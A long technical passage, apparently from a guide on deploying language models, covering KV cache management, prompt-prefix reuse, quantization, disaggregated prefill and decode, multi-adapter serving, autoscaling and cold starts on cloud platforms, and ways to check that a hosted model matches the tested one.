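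A paged cache can still fill up, because answers keep growing after the engine admits them. In Kwon and colleagues' design, vLLM then pauses the requests that arrived last, removes their cache from the GPU, and restores or recomputes it later, so those users see their answers stop partway and resume. The engine records these pauses as preemptions, which Verma recommends monitoring along with queue length, rejected requests and out-of-memory errors. Latency usually rises before anything fails. Kwon and colleagues found that it rose slowly with the request rate, and sharply once requests arrived faster than the server could finish them. The deployer can then shorten the context length, admit fewer requests at once, or add replicas, as the next section explains.

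### Reusing shared prompts

Many requests to a service begin with the same text. A customer-service assistant, for example, may put 2,000 tokens of instructions before every question. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they are identical for all users until their prompts diverge. An engine that keeps them can skip that part of the prefill and store one copy for everyone. For the 8-billion-weight model, 2,000 tokens take 250 MiB, so fifty simultaneous users would need about 12 GiB without sharing.

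*SGLang* (2023) describes an engine of the same name that automates this. After completing an answer, the engine keeps the cache in a tree in which prompts with the same beginning share a branch. For a new request, it follows the tree as far as the tokens match, reuses that part of the cache and computes only the rest. When memory runs short, it deletes the least recently used branches.

SGLang achieved up to 6.4 times the throughput of other systems, including an early vLLM, in tests that mostly used Llama models with 7 billion weights on small Nvidia A10G GPUs. Some of the gain came from improvements other than cache reuse, such as faster generation of structured output. Between 50 and 99 per cent of prompt tokens were already in the cache, but SGLang's developers had chosen tasks with a lot of shared text. The public site Chatbot Arena had rates in the same range in its first month with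 SGLang, at 52 per cent for one model and 74 per cent for another. The second model's time to first token fell by a factor of 1.7 on average. Chats with long answers gained almost nothing, because reuse speeds up only the prefill and decoding took most of the time.

Reuse stops at the first token that differs, as *Context Language Models* (2026) explains. A deployer who puts the current time or the user's name at the top of the prompt therefore loses nearly all the benefit, and the only signs are a slower first token and a higher bill. Fixed instructions should come first and anything that varies should come last. The loss is less visible with models that reason before answering, because chat services often remove the earlier reasoning from the conversation before the next turn, so the text after the gap no longer matches. *Context Language Models* describes a patch to SGLang that also reuses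 the text after the gap. The patch recovered a further 7.8 per cent of all prompt tokens, about two thirds of which had been lost to removed reasoning.

### Smaller numbers

Another way to make room is quantization, which stores the weights less precisely. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models*, describe reducing weights from 32 bits to 8 or 4, often with little loss of accuracy. Most models now come with 16-bit weights, so quantization usually shrinks them by half or three quarters. The "FP8" in the model name in Modal's sample command refers to an 8-bit format, which uses one byte per weight.

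The benefit depends on how full the GPU was. This table shows how many 8,192-token conversations fit in 72 GB, with the cache left at 2 bytes per value.

| Bytes per weight | 8 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 GB, 52 conversations | 64 GB, 3 conversations |
| 1 | 8 GB, 59 conversations | 32 GB, 18 conversations |
| ½ | 4 GB, 63 conversations | 16 GB, 26 conversations |

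One-byte weights leave 13 per cent more free memory with the 8-billion-weight model and six times as much with the 32-billion-weight model. Quantization can therefore decide whether the larger model fits on one GPU. For the smaller model on the same GPU, most of the memory saved isn't needed, but the GPU still has less to read for each token. In practice, 4-bit formats take slightly more than half a byte per weight because they also store scaling numbers. Quantization can also change the model's answers, which a later section covers.

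### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Chunking reduces the conflict between long prompts and ongoing answers but does not remove it. Large services therefore use separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode. A prefill machine processes the prompt, sends the resulting KV cache over the network to a decode machine, and moves on to the next prompt. The decode machine writes the answer without interruption. The operator can enlarge each group separately, adding prefill machines for a service that summarises long reports or decode machines for one that writes long answers.

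*DistServe* (2024), one of the papers that introduced the idea, reports up to 7.4 times lower cost per request than systems that mix the phases, while meeting set latency limits. By March 2026, *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) called the separation the industry standard. All major engines, including vLLM and SGLang, support it, and DeepSeek and Google's Gemini use it in production.

Each request now has to wait for its cache to cross the network. In the 8-billion-weight example, a 2,048-token prompt produces a 256 MiB cache. A 100-gigabit-per-second link moves that in about 20 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to decode one token. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 0.2 seconds, which most users would notice as a longer wait for the first token.

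The prefill and decode groups must also stay in balance. If prefill is too fast, finished caches pile up waiting for the decode machines, and if it is too slow, the decode machines stand idle, according to *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026). Separation tends to improve the time per token but can lengthen the time to first token, because new prompts queue for fewer machines, according to *Tropical* (2026). One response is to keep moving work between the groups. Noor and colleagues report that BanaServe, a system that does this, achieves 1.1 to 2.8 times the throughput of DistServe on long, bursty and mixed traffic.

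A deployer with one or two GPUs is probably better off without this technique. *RAPID-Serve* (2026) warns that it can be counterproductive with only a few machines, and that it helps less for small models and for traffic dominated by long answers. When Verma tried it on a single machine without a fast connection between the GPUs, moving the cache took more time than the separation saved.

### One base model, many adapters

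All of this assumes that everyone in a batch uses the same weights. A fully fine-tuned model has its own weights, so it needs its own GPU. Some platforms offer per-token prices only for adapters because adapters don't need a separate GPU.

An engine can apply an adapter in two ways. It can add BA to W once, before it starts, and run the merged model like any other. Merging adds no delay, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), but the merged copy serves only that adapter. The engine can also leave W unchanged, compute Wx and BAx separately for every token, and add them. Computing BAx adds very little work because B and A are so thin. Wx takes most of the computation and is the same operation for every adapter, so requests for different fine-tuned models can share a batch.

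*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes a server built around this second method. The server keeps all adapters in the computer's ordinary memory, which is much larger and cheaper than the GPU's. When a request names an adapter that isn't on the GPU, the server copies it there. In each pass, the GPU computes the shared part for the whole batch and then adds the right adapter's contribution to each request. The server also uses the queue to fetch the next batch's adapters early. Adapters and conversations share one pool of memory pages, so neither needs a fixed reserve.

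On one A100 with 80 GB, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters for Llama-7B and 7.61 with 2,000. Throughput fell by about 5 per cent because only the adapters in the current batch have to be on the GPU. Sheng and colleagues compared this with running merged copies of the model on vLLM, which could not yet load adapters. vLLM handled 2.04 requests a second with five copies and ran out of memory with 100. Merging was faster when there was only one adapter. The test traffic was artificial, with prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens and a few adapters receiving most of the requests.

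A rarely used adapter is cheap to host because it takes up little memory. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examined 7,051 public adapters on Hugging Face. The median file for a model with 8 billion weights was 160 MiB, which shrinks to about 80 MiB on the GPU. That is the same amount of memory as 640 tokens of conversation, and about 190 such adapters fit in the space of one more copy of the model. An adapter that nobody is using takes up only disk space or ordinary memory. In 2024, the company behind LoRAX, an open-source server of this type, put 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B on a public website and ran them all on one A100 (*LoRA Land*, 2024). At DigitalOcean's current price for an H100, 25 dedicated endpoints would cost about $79,000 a month, compared with $3,175 for one shared GPU.

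Real demand seems to suit this arrangement. Kliukovkin cites a production service with more than a thousand adapters for one model in one region, where the five most popular received over 70 per cent of requests. But the evidence is thin. Kliukovkin found no public record of language-model traffic that shows which adapter each request used, so most researchers make up their own traffic data.

The claimed speeds of S-LoRA's successors are hard to compare because their baselines differ. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 systems for serving many variants of one model and found gains over "vLLM" ranging from a few per cent to 57.9 times, but "vLLM" meant at least five different set-ups, including merged copies and the bare base model. The gains over vLLM's current adapter support are often small. One 2026 system, EpiLoRA, was 5 to 9 per cent faster with 32 adapters. Another, LoRazor, was 4 to 12 per cent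 faster with four adapters and up to three times faster with 128, but it stops applying the adapter partway through a request, which can change the answer. For a deployer with a few dozen adapters, an ordinary engine is probably good enough.

vLLM and SGLang can both load and remove adapters while running, mix them in a batch and keep the recently used ones on the GPU. Other software does less. llama.cpp, an engine popular on small machines, does not batch requests that use different adapters, and the documentation for KServe, a tool for running models on Kubernetes, describes loading adapters only at start-up.

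Shared hosting has problems that a dedicated endpoint avoids. Engines limit how many adapters can be on the GPU at once, and requests for others must wait, so users of a rarely used adapter may wait longer than everyone else for the first token. Engines also limit an adapter's rank, the narrow dimension of B and A. About four in ten of the adapters in Kliukovkin's census had a rank of 32 or more, and a server set to a maximum of 16 would reject them. None of the 62 systems protects one customer's speed from another customer's burst of traffic.

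Adapters also limit prompt reuse. A model computes different keys and values for the same text with each adapter, so the engine must store a separate set for each, as *ForkKV* (2026) explains. If 50 adapters use the same 2,000-token instructions, the cache holds 50 sets of keys and values for those instructions. Researchers have proposed ways for adapters to share part of the cache, but Kliukovkin found that nearly all these methods either approximate the answer or require retraining the adapter.

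## Scaling up, scaling down and slow starts

When a replica's KV cache is full, new requests have to wait, and the usual remedy is to start another replica. Platforms can do this automatically, which is called autoscaling. The deployer chooses a signal that measures load, a target for that signal, a minimum and maximum number of replicas, and a delay before the platform removes one. These settings are hard to get right because a new replica often needs more than a minute to start, and traffic can quadruple in less time than that.

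### How many replicas a service needs

Little's law, a standard result from the study of queues, gives the load:

requests in progress = arrival rate × time per request

The 8-billion-weight model in the previous section had room for 52 conversations on one GPU. If each request takes 10 seconds, that replica can finish 5.2 requests a second. Suppose a newspaper links to the service and traffic jumps to 20 requests a second. The service then has to handle 20 × 10 = 200 requests at once, and 200 ÷ 52 is 3.85, so it needs four replicas.

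The three new replicas take time to start. Kim and colleagues measured a cold start, the start of a replica from nothing, at 74 seconds for a model of about this size. In that time, 20 requests arrive every second and the first replica finishes 5.2, so a backlog of about 1,100 requests builds up. Four replicas finish 20.8 requests a second, only 0.8 more than arrive, so the backlog clears slowly.

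| Replicas running after the cold start | Requests finished per second | Time to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.8 | 23 minutes |
| 5 | 26.0 | 3 minutes |
| 6 | 31.2 | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 8 | 41.6 | 50 seconds |

The table's figures are for a single queue shared by all replicas. If the platform instead assigns each request to a replica on arrival, the 1,100 requests stay with the first replica, and the last of them waits three and a half minutes while the new replicas have spare capacity. The platform also needs time to detect the jump. If that takes a minute, the backlog reaches nearly 2,000 requests before the new replicas can help.

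Gradual growth is much easier to handle. If the platform starts a second replica when the first reaches 60 per cent of its capacity, traffic can grow by about 1.7 requests per second each minute without a queue forming during the 74-second start. With a trigger at 80 per cent, traffic can grow only half as fast. A lower trigger therefore costs more in idle GPUs but gives the service more time to add capacity.

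The 10-second request time should come from a test under full load, because a request takes longer when it shares the GPU with 51 others. A deployer who times a single test prompt will overestimate a replica's capacity.

### Choosing the signal

Platforms most readily offer GPU use as the signal for scaling. Hugging Face's *Autoscaling* describes a rule that adds a replica when average GPU use over one minute reaches 80 per cent. Vertex AI, which Google Cloud is merging into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, aims for 60 per cent by default. According to Google Cloud's *Scale inference nodes by using autoscaling*, it scales on CPU or GPU use, whichever is higher, so an unrelated program that keeps the CPU busy can make it add unneeded GPUs. A deployment that scales on CPU use alone won't grow even when its GPUs are overloaded.

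GPU utilisation is a poor guide to a language model's spare capacity because it usually measures the share of time in which the GPU is doing any work. A GPU decoding a single conversation is busy nearly all the time, even though it may produce less than a hundredth of the tokens it could with a full batch. If 20 long conversations are spread over 20 replicas, an autoscaler with a 60 per cent utilisation target would add more replicas when one could hold all 20 conversations.

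Hugging Face's other rule counts pending requests and adds a replica when there have been more than 1.5 per replica over the past 20 seconds. A request is pending until the endpoint returns an HTTP status, the code at the start of every web reply. If the application waits for whole answers instead of streaming them, every request in progress probably counts as pending. Two simultaneous users are then enough to trigger a second replica, and 52 users would trigger 35 replicas, or the maximum if that is lower. A threshold of 30 or 40 would suit the example service better, and the deployer can change it.

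SageMaker, Amazon's service for hosting customers' own models, lets the deployer choose the signal that triggers scaling. AWS's *Auto scaling policy overview* recommends target tracking, in which the deployer sets a target value for a metric and AWS adds or removes machines to stay close to it. Its example target is 70 requests per machine per minute. Little's law shows that the right target depends heavily on how long each answer takes. The example replica can finish 312 ten-second requests a minute, so a target of 70 would leave more than three quarters of its capacity unused. With a reasoning model whose answers take 45 seconds, the same replica could finish only 69 a minute, so it would be full before AWS added another.

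The engine's own measurements show more directly how close a replica is to its limit. For vLLM, Google can scale on the share of the KV cache in use or the number of waiting requests, though both options are in preview and off by default. The number of waiting requests stays at zero until a replica is full, so a rule based on it alone adds replicas only when users are already waiting. KV cache use rises earlier and is probably the better signal for a service with long conversations.

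Platforms add replicas quickly and remove them slowly, because removing one too early means another cold start. Hugging Face checks every minute whether to add a replica and every two minutes whether to remove one, and applies a 300-second stabilisation period when it scales down. SageMaker waits 300 seconds between changes in either direction by default, but the sample policy in AWS's *Define a scaling policy* uses 300 seconds for adding machines and 600 for removing them.

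If the deployer knows when traffic will rise, they can schedule extra capacity in advance to avoid reacting late. SageMaker can change capacity at set times, once or repeatedly, but only through its command line or API. A deployer who expects a jump on launch day can also raise the minimum number of replicas the evening before and lower it afterwards.

### Scaling to zero

For a tool that employees use for ten hours each weekday, scaling to zero cuts the GPU bill by about two thirds. The first user each morning has to wait for a cold start, and platforms differ in how they handle that first request.

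| | Hugging Face | Google Vertex AI | Amazon SageMaker | Bedrock Custom Model Import |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the deployer sets | Scale to zero, with a minimum of 0 | A minimum of 0, through a preview version of the API | A minimum of 0 in two places, plus a wake-up rule and an alarm | Nothing |
| Idle time before zero | 1 hour by default | 1 hour by default, adjustable from 5 minutes to 8 hours | Depends on the deployer's policy | 5 minutes or about an hour (see below) |
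| First request afterwards | Error 503, or held if the request asks for it | Error 429, and Google drops the request | Error | May end in a "not ready" error |

Of the three companies, only Hugging Face documents a way to hold the first request. The application adds an `X-Scale-Up-Timeout` header, set in seconds, and the platform holds the request until a replica is ready or the time runs out. Even so, Hugging Face advises against scaling to zero for applications that have to respond quickly.

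Google excludes some deployments from scaling to zero, including endpoints that host several models and models that need GPUs in more than one machine. It also warns that GPUs may be unavailable when the endpoint restarts, unless the customer has reserved some. Google removes a deployment after 30 days at zero, so a service that people use only in tax season would be gone when they came back to it. Google's error code, 429, normally means "too many requests", so an application may treat it as a rate limit and wait much longer than it needs to.

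On SageMaker, an endpoint can scale to zero machines only if the deployer has packaged the model as an "inference component", a unit that AWS can place on machines and copy. The rule that removes machines can't add the first one back, because an endpoint with no machines has no load to measure. AWS's *Scale an endpoint to zero instances* therefore adds a separate rule that starts one copy of the model, and an alarm that triggers the rule when requests fail for lack of a machine. Starting the machine takes several minutes, during which every request returns an error.

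The sample alarm goes off only when more than one request fails within a minute, so a single request does not start the endpoint. Many programs retry automatically and will reach two failures in that time, but a person who clicks once and leaves will not. A deployer who copies the sample should change the comparison to "greater than or equal to".

Bedrock's Custom Model Import scales to zero without any configuration. According to AWS's *Invoke your imported model*, AWS starts restoring a removed model when the next request arrives. The caller may get a `ModelNotReadyException` error. AWS's client software then retries with increasingly long pauses, and the deployer can raise the number of attempts. The restoration time depends on the model's size and how much spare hardware AWS has at the time.

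Customers cannot pay to keep an imported model permanently loaded. AWS's *How do I troubleshoot the ModelNotReadyException error when I use imported models* instead suggests a "heartbeat", a scheduled program that calls the model every 30 to 50 minutes to keep it in memory. The article says AWS typically removes a model after an hour without use, which conflicts with the five-minute limit used for the costs in the section on hosting. If five minutes is right, each heartbeat causes a new cold start and costs $0.57 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and a user who arrives 20 minutes later still has to wait for another cold start. If an hour is right and AWS bills for all of it, the heartbeat costs about $165 a day. The deployer can check which applies by watching the `ModelCopy` metric, the count of running copies that AWS uses to calculate the bill.

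### Where the time goes in a cold start

Most research on faster cold starts has focused on moving the weights to the GPU more quickly. Kim and colleagues found that for small models this transfer is a minor part of the wait. They timed vLLM as it started Qwen2.5-7B on a server that had the software installed and the weights on its own disk but had never run the model.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
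|---|---|---|
| Process start | The first program starts and imports its Python libraries | 7.5 |
| Engine setup | A second program starts, imports the same libraries, connects to the GPU and reads the model's configuration | 17.2 |
| Loading weights | The server copies 15 GB from disk to the GPU | 6.9 |
| Compilation | vLLM turns the model's Python code into fast GPU code | 24.4 |
| Memory profiling | vLLM works out how large the KV cache can be | 12.6 |
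| Remaining steps | vLLM records the GPU's work for reuse and produces the first token | 5.7 |
| Total | | 74.3 |

Across six models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the total ranged from 57 to 85 seconds, and loading the weights took 5 to 11 per cent of that time.

Loading matters more for larger models. In *InstantInfer*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2026) timed how long vLLM took to start with a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Starting the processes took 26 seconds, building the model and loading its weights took 58, and compilation and other preparation took 23. Loading was probably slow because the engine reads the weights in thousands of irregular pieces, while disks are fastest with large blocks. They also measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models below 10 billion weights, 160 seconds for around 70 billion and 300 seconds above 400 billion. A model that was already running answered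 a 1,000-token prompt in less than a second.

These times all assume that a machine is ready. To add a replica, a platform must first detect the load, find a free machine, and download the container and the weights, according to AWS's *Introducing container caching in Amazon SageMaker AI for faster model scaling*. AWS's *Reduce inference cold starts on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with model caching* reports that this can take 30 minutes or more for a model of more than 600 GB, such as DeepSeek-R1. AWS can now store the weights and container on the machines in advance. Reading 600 GB from a local disk at the 7 GB a second that AWS quotes takes about a minute and a half. AWS can also store only the container in advance, which helps services that add replicas often.

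### Starting faster

Much of the work in a cold start gives the same result every time. Kim and colleagues found that vLLM spends about ten seconds inspecting Qwen2.5-7B to produce 748 bytes of information. Compilation produces 34 MB of files. When two servers did this work separately, their results matched except for a few bytes that recorded timings. Other steps are the same for every model, such as vLLM's second import of the Python libraries, which takes nearly six seconds.

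Their system, CAIRN, avoids both kinds of repetition. The first server to start a model writes the weights, the compiled files and the other results to a pool of memory that all the servers in the cluster can read. The other servers use them from there, without their own copy of the weights. Each server also keeps a "warm container" for each GPU, a pair of programs that have finished every step that doesn't depend on the model. When a request arrives, the warm container takes on whichever model the request needs. The server then makes a replacement in 7.6 seconds instead of 13.9 by starting from a template program that has already imported the libraries.

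Using a warm container and a shared pool together cut cold starts for the six models from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. For Qwen2.5-7B, the warm container alone cut the time by 24 per cent, the shared pool alone by 53 per cent, and the two together by 78 per cent. In a one-hour test with 403 requests for five models on two servers, the median time to first token fell from 32.5 to 11.8 seconds, which is still a long wait for a chat user.

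The shared pool relies on CXL, a type of connection that lets several machines use the same memory. Kim and colleagues had no CXL switch, so they ran both servers as virtual machines on one computer and used its ordinary memory as the pool. Speeds on real CXL hardware may therefore differ. For the models with 3 to 14 billion weights, CAIRN was only about twice as fast as a server that had run the model before and kept its files.

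A deployer can get part of this gain without special hardware by reusing compiled files, which mattered most in Kim and colleagues' tests. Without them, a 16-second start took 42 seconds. vLLM saves these files on the server's disk, and at 34 MB they are small enough to copy to each new replica over an ordinary network. They work only with the same GPU type and software versions, so the first start after an engine upgrade will be slow again. AWS stores compiled files for models that customers import into Bedrock, so that compilation does not lengthen their cold starts.

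Yuan and colleagues took a different approach with InstantInfer, which runs independent start-up steps at the same time and merges many small disk reads into large ones. It produced the first token up to 7.2 times sooner. The two systems mostly speed up different stages, so a platform could in principle combine them.

### Many rarely used models on few GPUs

Faster starts also make it cheaper for a platform to host models that few people use. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, found that 94.1 per cent of the 779 models on Alibaba's cloud received 1.35 per cent of the requests but occupied 17.7 per cent of about 30,000 GPUs, or roughly 5,300. Each of those GPUs handled fewer than 0.2 requests a second.

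Fully fine-tuned models can't share weights the way adapters do, and an 80 GB GPU has room for only two models with 14 billion weights. Loading each model when someone asks for it helps less than one might expect, because answers take a long time. Xiang and colleagues consider 100 models that each receive 0.037 requests a second, about one every 27 seconds, with answers that take 16.8 seconds. By Little's law, about 62 requests are in progress at any moment. If requests arrive at random, the expected number of models with at least one request in progress is

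M × (1 − e^(−λT))

where M is the number of models, λ the arrival rate for each model and T the time per request. In this case it is about 46. If a GPU has to finish its current answers before it can switch to another model, the platform needs about 46 GPUs to handle 3.7 requests a second. Had all 62 requests been for one small model, two GPUs could have been enough.

Aegaeon switches models in the middle of an answer. It pauses one model, moves the KV cache of its conversations to the computer's ordinary memory, runs another model for a while and then returns to the first. Users don't have to notice the pause, because a GPU produces tokens faster than people read them and the application can show the tokens it already has. This only works if switching is quick. Aegaeon cut the delay by up to 97 per cent, to less than a second, by reusing parts of the engine and managing memory itself.

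In tests with 16 GPUs, ten of which did the decoding, Aegaeon served up to 70 models. Xiang and colleagues report this as seven models per GPU, but it is closer to four if the six prefill GPUs are counted. The deadlines were generous, at 10 seconds for the first token and 100 milliseconds for each one after that. With deadlines of 2 seconds for the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, Aegaeon did no better than a system that keeps two models permanently on each GPU.

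In production, Aegaeon reduced the GPUs for 47 models from 1,192 to 213, and Xiang and colleagues saw no missed targets or outages over 70 hours. One copy of each model would take only 104 GPUs, because the 28 small ones need one GPU each and the 19 large ones need four. Alibaba was running many spare copies to cover peaks and failures, and the pool seems to have saved GPUs mainly by letting the models share that reserve, rather than by packing many models onto each GPU. More recent work, such as *Prism* by Yu, Qiao and colleagues, also tries to fit several models onto one GPU by moving memory between them.

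A deployer can't set up this kind of pooling on a rented endpoint that serves one model. Pooling affects deployers through the platform's prices for rarely used models and the wait for the first token.

### How scaling goes wrong

Slow starts first show up as timeouts. Kim and colleagues simulated 64 GPUs serving 160 models, with bursts of traffic averaging 3.2 requests a second. With ordinary cold starts, 15.6 per cent of requests waited more than 300 seconds for a first token. CAIRN's faster starts reduced this to 2.1 per cent, but they made much less difference at 4.8 requests a second, when all the GPUs were busy. Most applications give up long before 300 seconds and often resend the request, which can make the backlog worse because the engine may still be working on the abandoned one.

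Some services repeatedly gain and lose replicas, which engineers call flapping. For example, a newsletter might send a one-minute burst of readers to a service every 15 minutes. The platform starts a new replica, but it is ready only after the burst has ended. It sits idle until the platform removes it, and the next burst starts the cycle again. The deployer pays for the extra replica, but no reader gets a faster answer. In the monitoring charts, the number of replicas repeatedly rises and falls, while the time to first token is as bad in each burst as in the last. AWS recommends a longer cooldown when this happens and notes that several scaling rules on one endpoint can also cause it. If the bursts are regular, keeping the extra replica running may cost little more and would help.

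Quota limits are harder to spot because the settings look correct. Google counts the GPUs a project is currently using, so it accepts two endpoints with a maximum of six GPUs each under a quota of eight. When both are busy, one stops adding replicas before it reaches its maximum, and its queue grows. A shortage of GPUs in the region looks the same to users, but a larger quota doesn't fix it. Google also lets a deployer accept a deployment as successful before all its replicas have started, and if some fail, the error appears only in the status message.

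The most expensive mistake is forgetting about a running endpoint. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints (dedicated) documentation* explains that an endpoint keeps running when it receives no requests unless the deployer has allowed scaling to zero. At DigitalOcean's price, one forgotten H100 costs $3,175 a month. Scaling to zero doesn't help if a monitoring tool calls the model every ten minutes to check that the service is up.

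Autoscaling can multiply such a bill. Ten replicas at the same price cost about $1,060 a day, and a faulty program that repeats its requests, or a stranger with a stolen key, can trigger all ten. AWS's example policy for scaling to zero has a target of one request per copy, so a deployer who reused it for the service with 20 requests a second would soon be running the maximum number of copies. SageMaker doesn't enforce a limit on that maximum. Deployers should therefore set it based on their budget as well as the expected traffic. They should also set a separate alert on spending, since a service that is scaling up as configured may not trigger any other alarm.

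## Checking that the hosted model matches the one that was tested

Autoscaling works as intended only if every replica gives the same answers as the copy the deployer tested. Even if the weights are identical, the answers also depend on the host's number format, the markup around each message, the length limits and the rule for picking the next token. A deployer who tests a model on one machine and launches it on another has tested a slightly different system, and the difference can break an application without producing an error message.

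### How far hosts differ

Open-weight models make the comparison easy because many companies host the same weights. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, compared hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes "surprising differences" between hosts on a mathematics contest that was run 32 times on each. The blogger Nils Durner reported that Amazon Bedrock scored 6.3 points below the leading hosts on graduate-level science questions.

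A year later the company turned the comparison into a regular index. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs the official weights on its own servers and expresses each host's score as a percentage of that reference score. The index gives equal weight to three tests: 500 tool-calling tasks (in which the model calls other programs in a set format), 250 hard exam questions, and 25 questions about documents of around 100,000 tokens. These are some of the autumn 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

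| Host | Accuracy, % of reference | Cost per benchmark task |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 104 | $0.35 |
| CoreWeave | 100 | $0.07 |
| Microsoft Azure | 97 | $0.35 |
| Novita | 93 | $0.12 |
| Cerebras | 92 | $0.76 |
| Groq | 90 | $0.32 |
| Together AI | 81 | $0.35 |
| Google Vertex | 78 | $0.21 |

The other seven hosts scored between 97 and 102. Price is a poor guide, since the cheapest host matched the reference and the most expensive did not. Bedrock's 104 is probably noise, but it suggests that Amazon has fixed whatever problem it had in 2025. Old comparisons can therefore make a host look better or worse than it is now. The gaps also depend on the model. When the index started, most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

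An average score can hide a serious fault. In August, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints got 22 per cent of tool-calling tasks right, against 37 per cent for the reference. Such an endpoint would still score 86 per cent overall if it were perfect on the other two tests.

### Chat templates

A chat model receives a conversation as a single text. The chat template is the code that combines the separate messages into that text and marks where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin. The model learned from text in exactly this format, so small formatting mistakes can have large effects.

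Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, publishes a test that sends the same prompts to different hosts and compares their tool calls with those of Moonshot's own API. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran this test on a copy of Kimi K2 served with vLLM. Moonshot's API made about 1,290 valid tool calls in 4,000 requests, and the vLLM copy made 218. The copy still completed 3,997 of the requests, so a monitor that counts failed requests would not have detected the problem.

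The engineer found three faults:

- For security reasons, vLLM passes a template only the settings that its code declares by name. Kimi's template had not declared the one that adds the marker opening the model's turn. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a list, and the template printed the list's code into the prompt.
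- Kimi K2 expects tool-call labels like `functions.search:2`. When earlier turns used another format, the model imitated it, and vLLM's parser threw the call away. Moonshot's API renames old labels before the model sees them.

To find the first fault, the engineer built the prompt outside vLLM and sent it to a lower-level endpoint that applies no template, and most of the failures disappeared. After Moonshot corrected the template, the vLLM copy attempted 1,325 tool calls, close to the official number, but only about 1,000 were valid. The invalid ones included calls to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's API prevents calls to unoffered tools by restricting which tokens the model can produce, which vLLM could not yet do for this model.

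Fine-tuning can cause another mismatch if the deployer trained the model with a modified template but the platform applies the base model's. This is worth checking on any platform that, like Modal, reuses a base model's settings for customers' weights.

### Sampling settings and length limits

Engines usually pick each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. The temperature setting makes unlikely tokens more or less common, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traced a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong values for such settings. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

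Length limits do more damage. Among hosts of GLM-5.2, those with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the exam questions, because the limit cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Some gpt-oss-120b endpoints produced far fewer reasoning tokens than others at the same nominal setting. For both models, the lowest-scoring endpoints wrote about half as many tokens as the reference, so average answer length is a warning sign that is easy to check. Short context windows cause similar problems with long inputs. The one-GPU Foundry template for Qwen3-32B has a 40,000-token context window, which is too short for any question in the 100,000-token document test.

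### Number formats

Quantization rounds every weight, which slightly changes the next-token probabilities. Whether the change is detectable depends on the model and the questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit copies of a small Qwen model and could reliably tell them apart only with the right prompts. Its test did not flag two identical 16-bit copies as different.

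A model hosted in a 4-bit format may be running as intended. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with much of the model already in a 4-bit format, and Artificial Analysis uses that format for its reference. For a fine-tuned model, the important check is whether the host uses the format that the deployer tested. Long answers are a better test than short ones because small errors can accumulate over more tokens. Moonshot includes a mathematics contest with long solutions in its checks to catch quantization damage and KV cache bugs that short tests miss.

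### Engine bugs and silent updates

A model can also change while it is in service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in detail how this happened to Claude in August and September 2025.

The first bug, on 5 August, sent 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed sent many more requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of requests were affected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users kept getting worse answers while others noticed nothing. The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates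 the model's code for Google's TPU chips. It sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic did not fix most of this until early September. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The problem also affected only 0.8 per cent of requests, so about two questions in a 250-question test would reach the wrong servers, too few to change the score much. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on its production systems.

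Platforms also replace models. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's changelog for 29 January, when the company redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. An application that kept using the old name would have received answers from the new model with no error message.

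Chauvin and colleagues' method relies on prompts for which the model's two likeliest first tokens are almost tied. Even at temperature zero, the endpoint sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the endpoint then returns only one of them. Five such prompts with three answers each are enough for a check, and hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year. They found suitable prompts for 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched.

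### Comparing two endpoints from their answers alone

A change detector needs only the endpoint's own past answers, so it can't show whether the endpoint was right to begin with. For that, the deployer needs a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. They collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from both the trusted copy and the endpoint. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the copies is then

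D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × S(trusted, endpoint)

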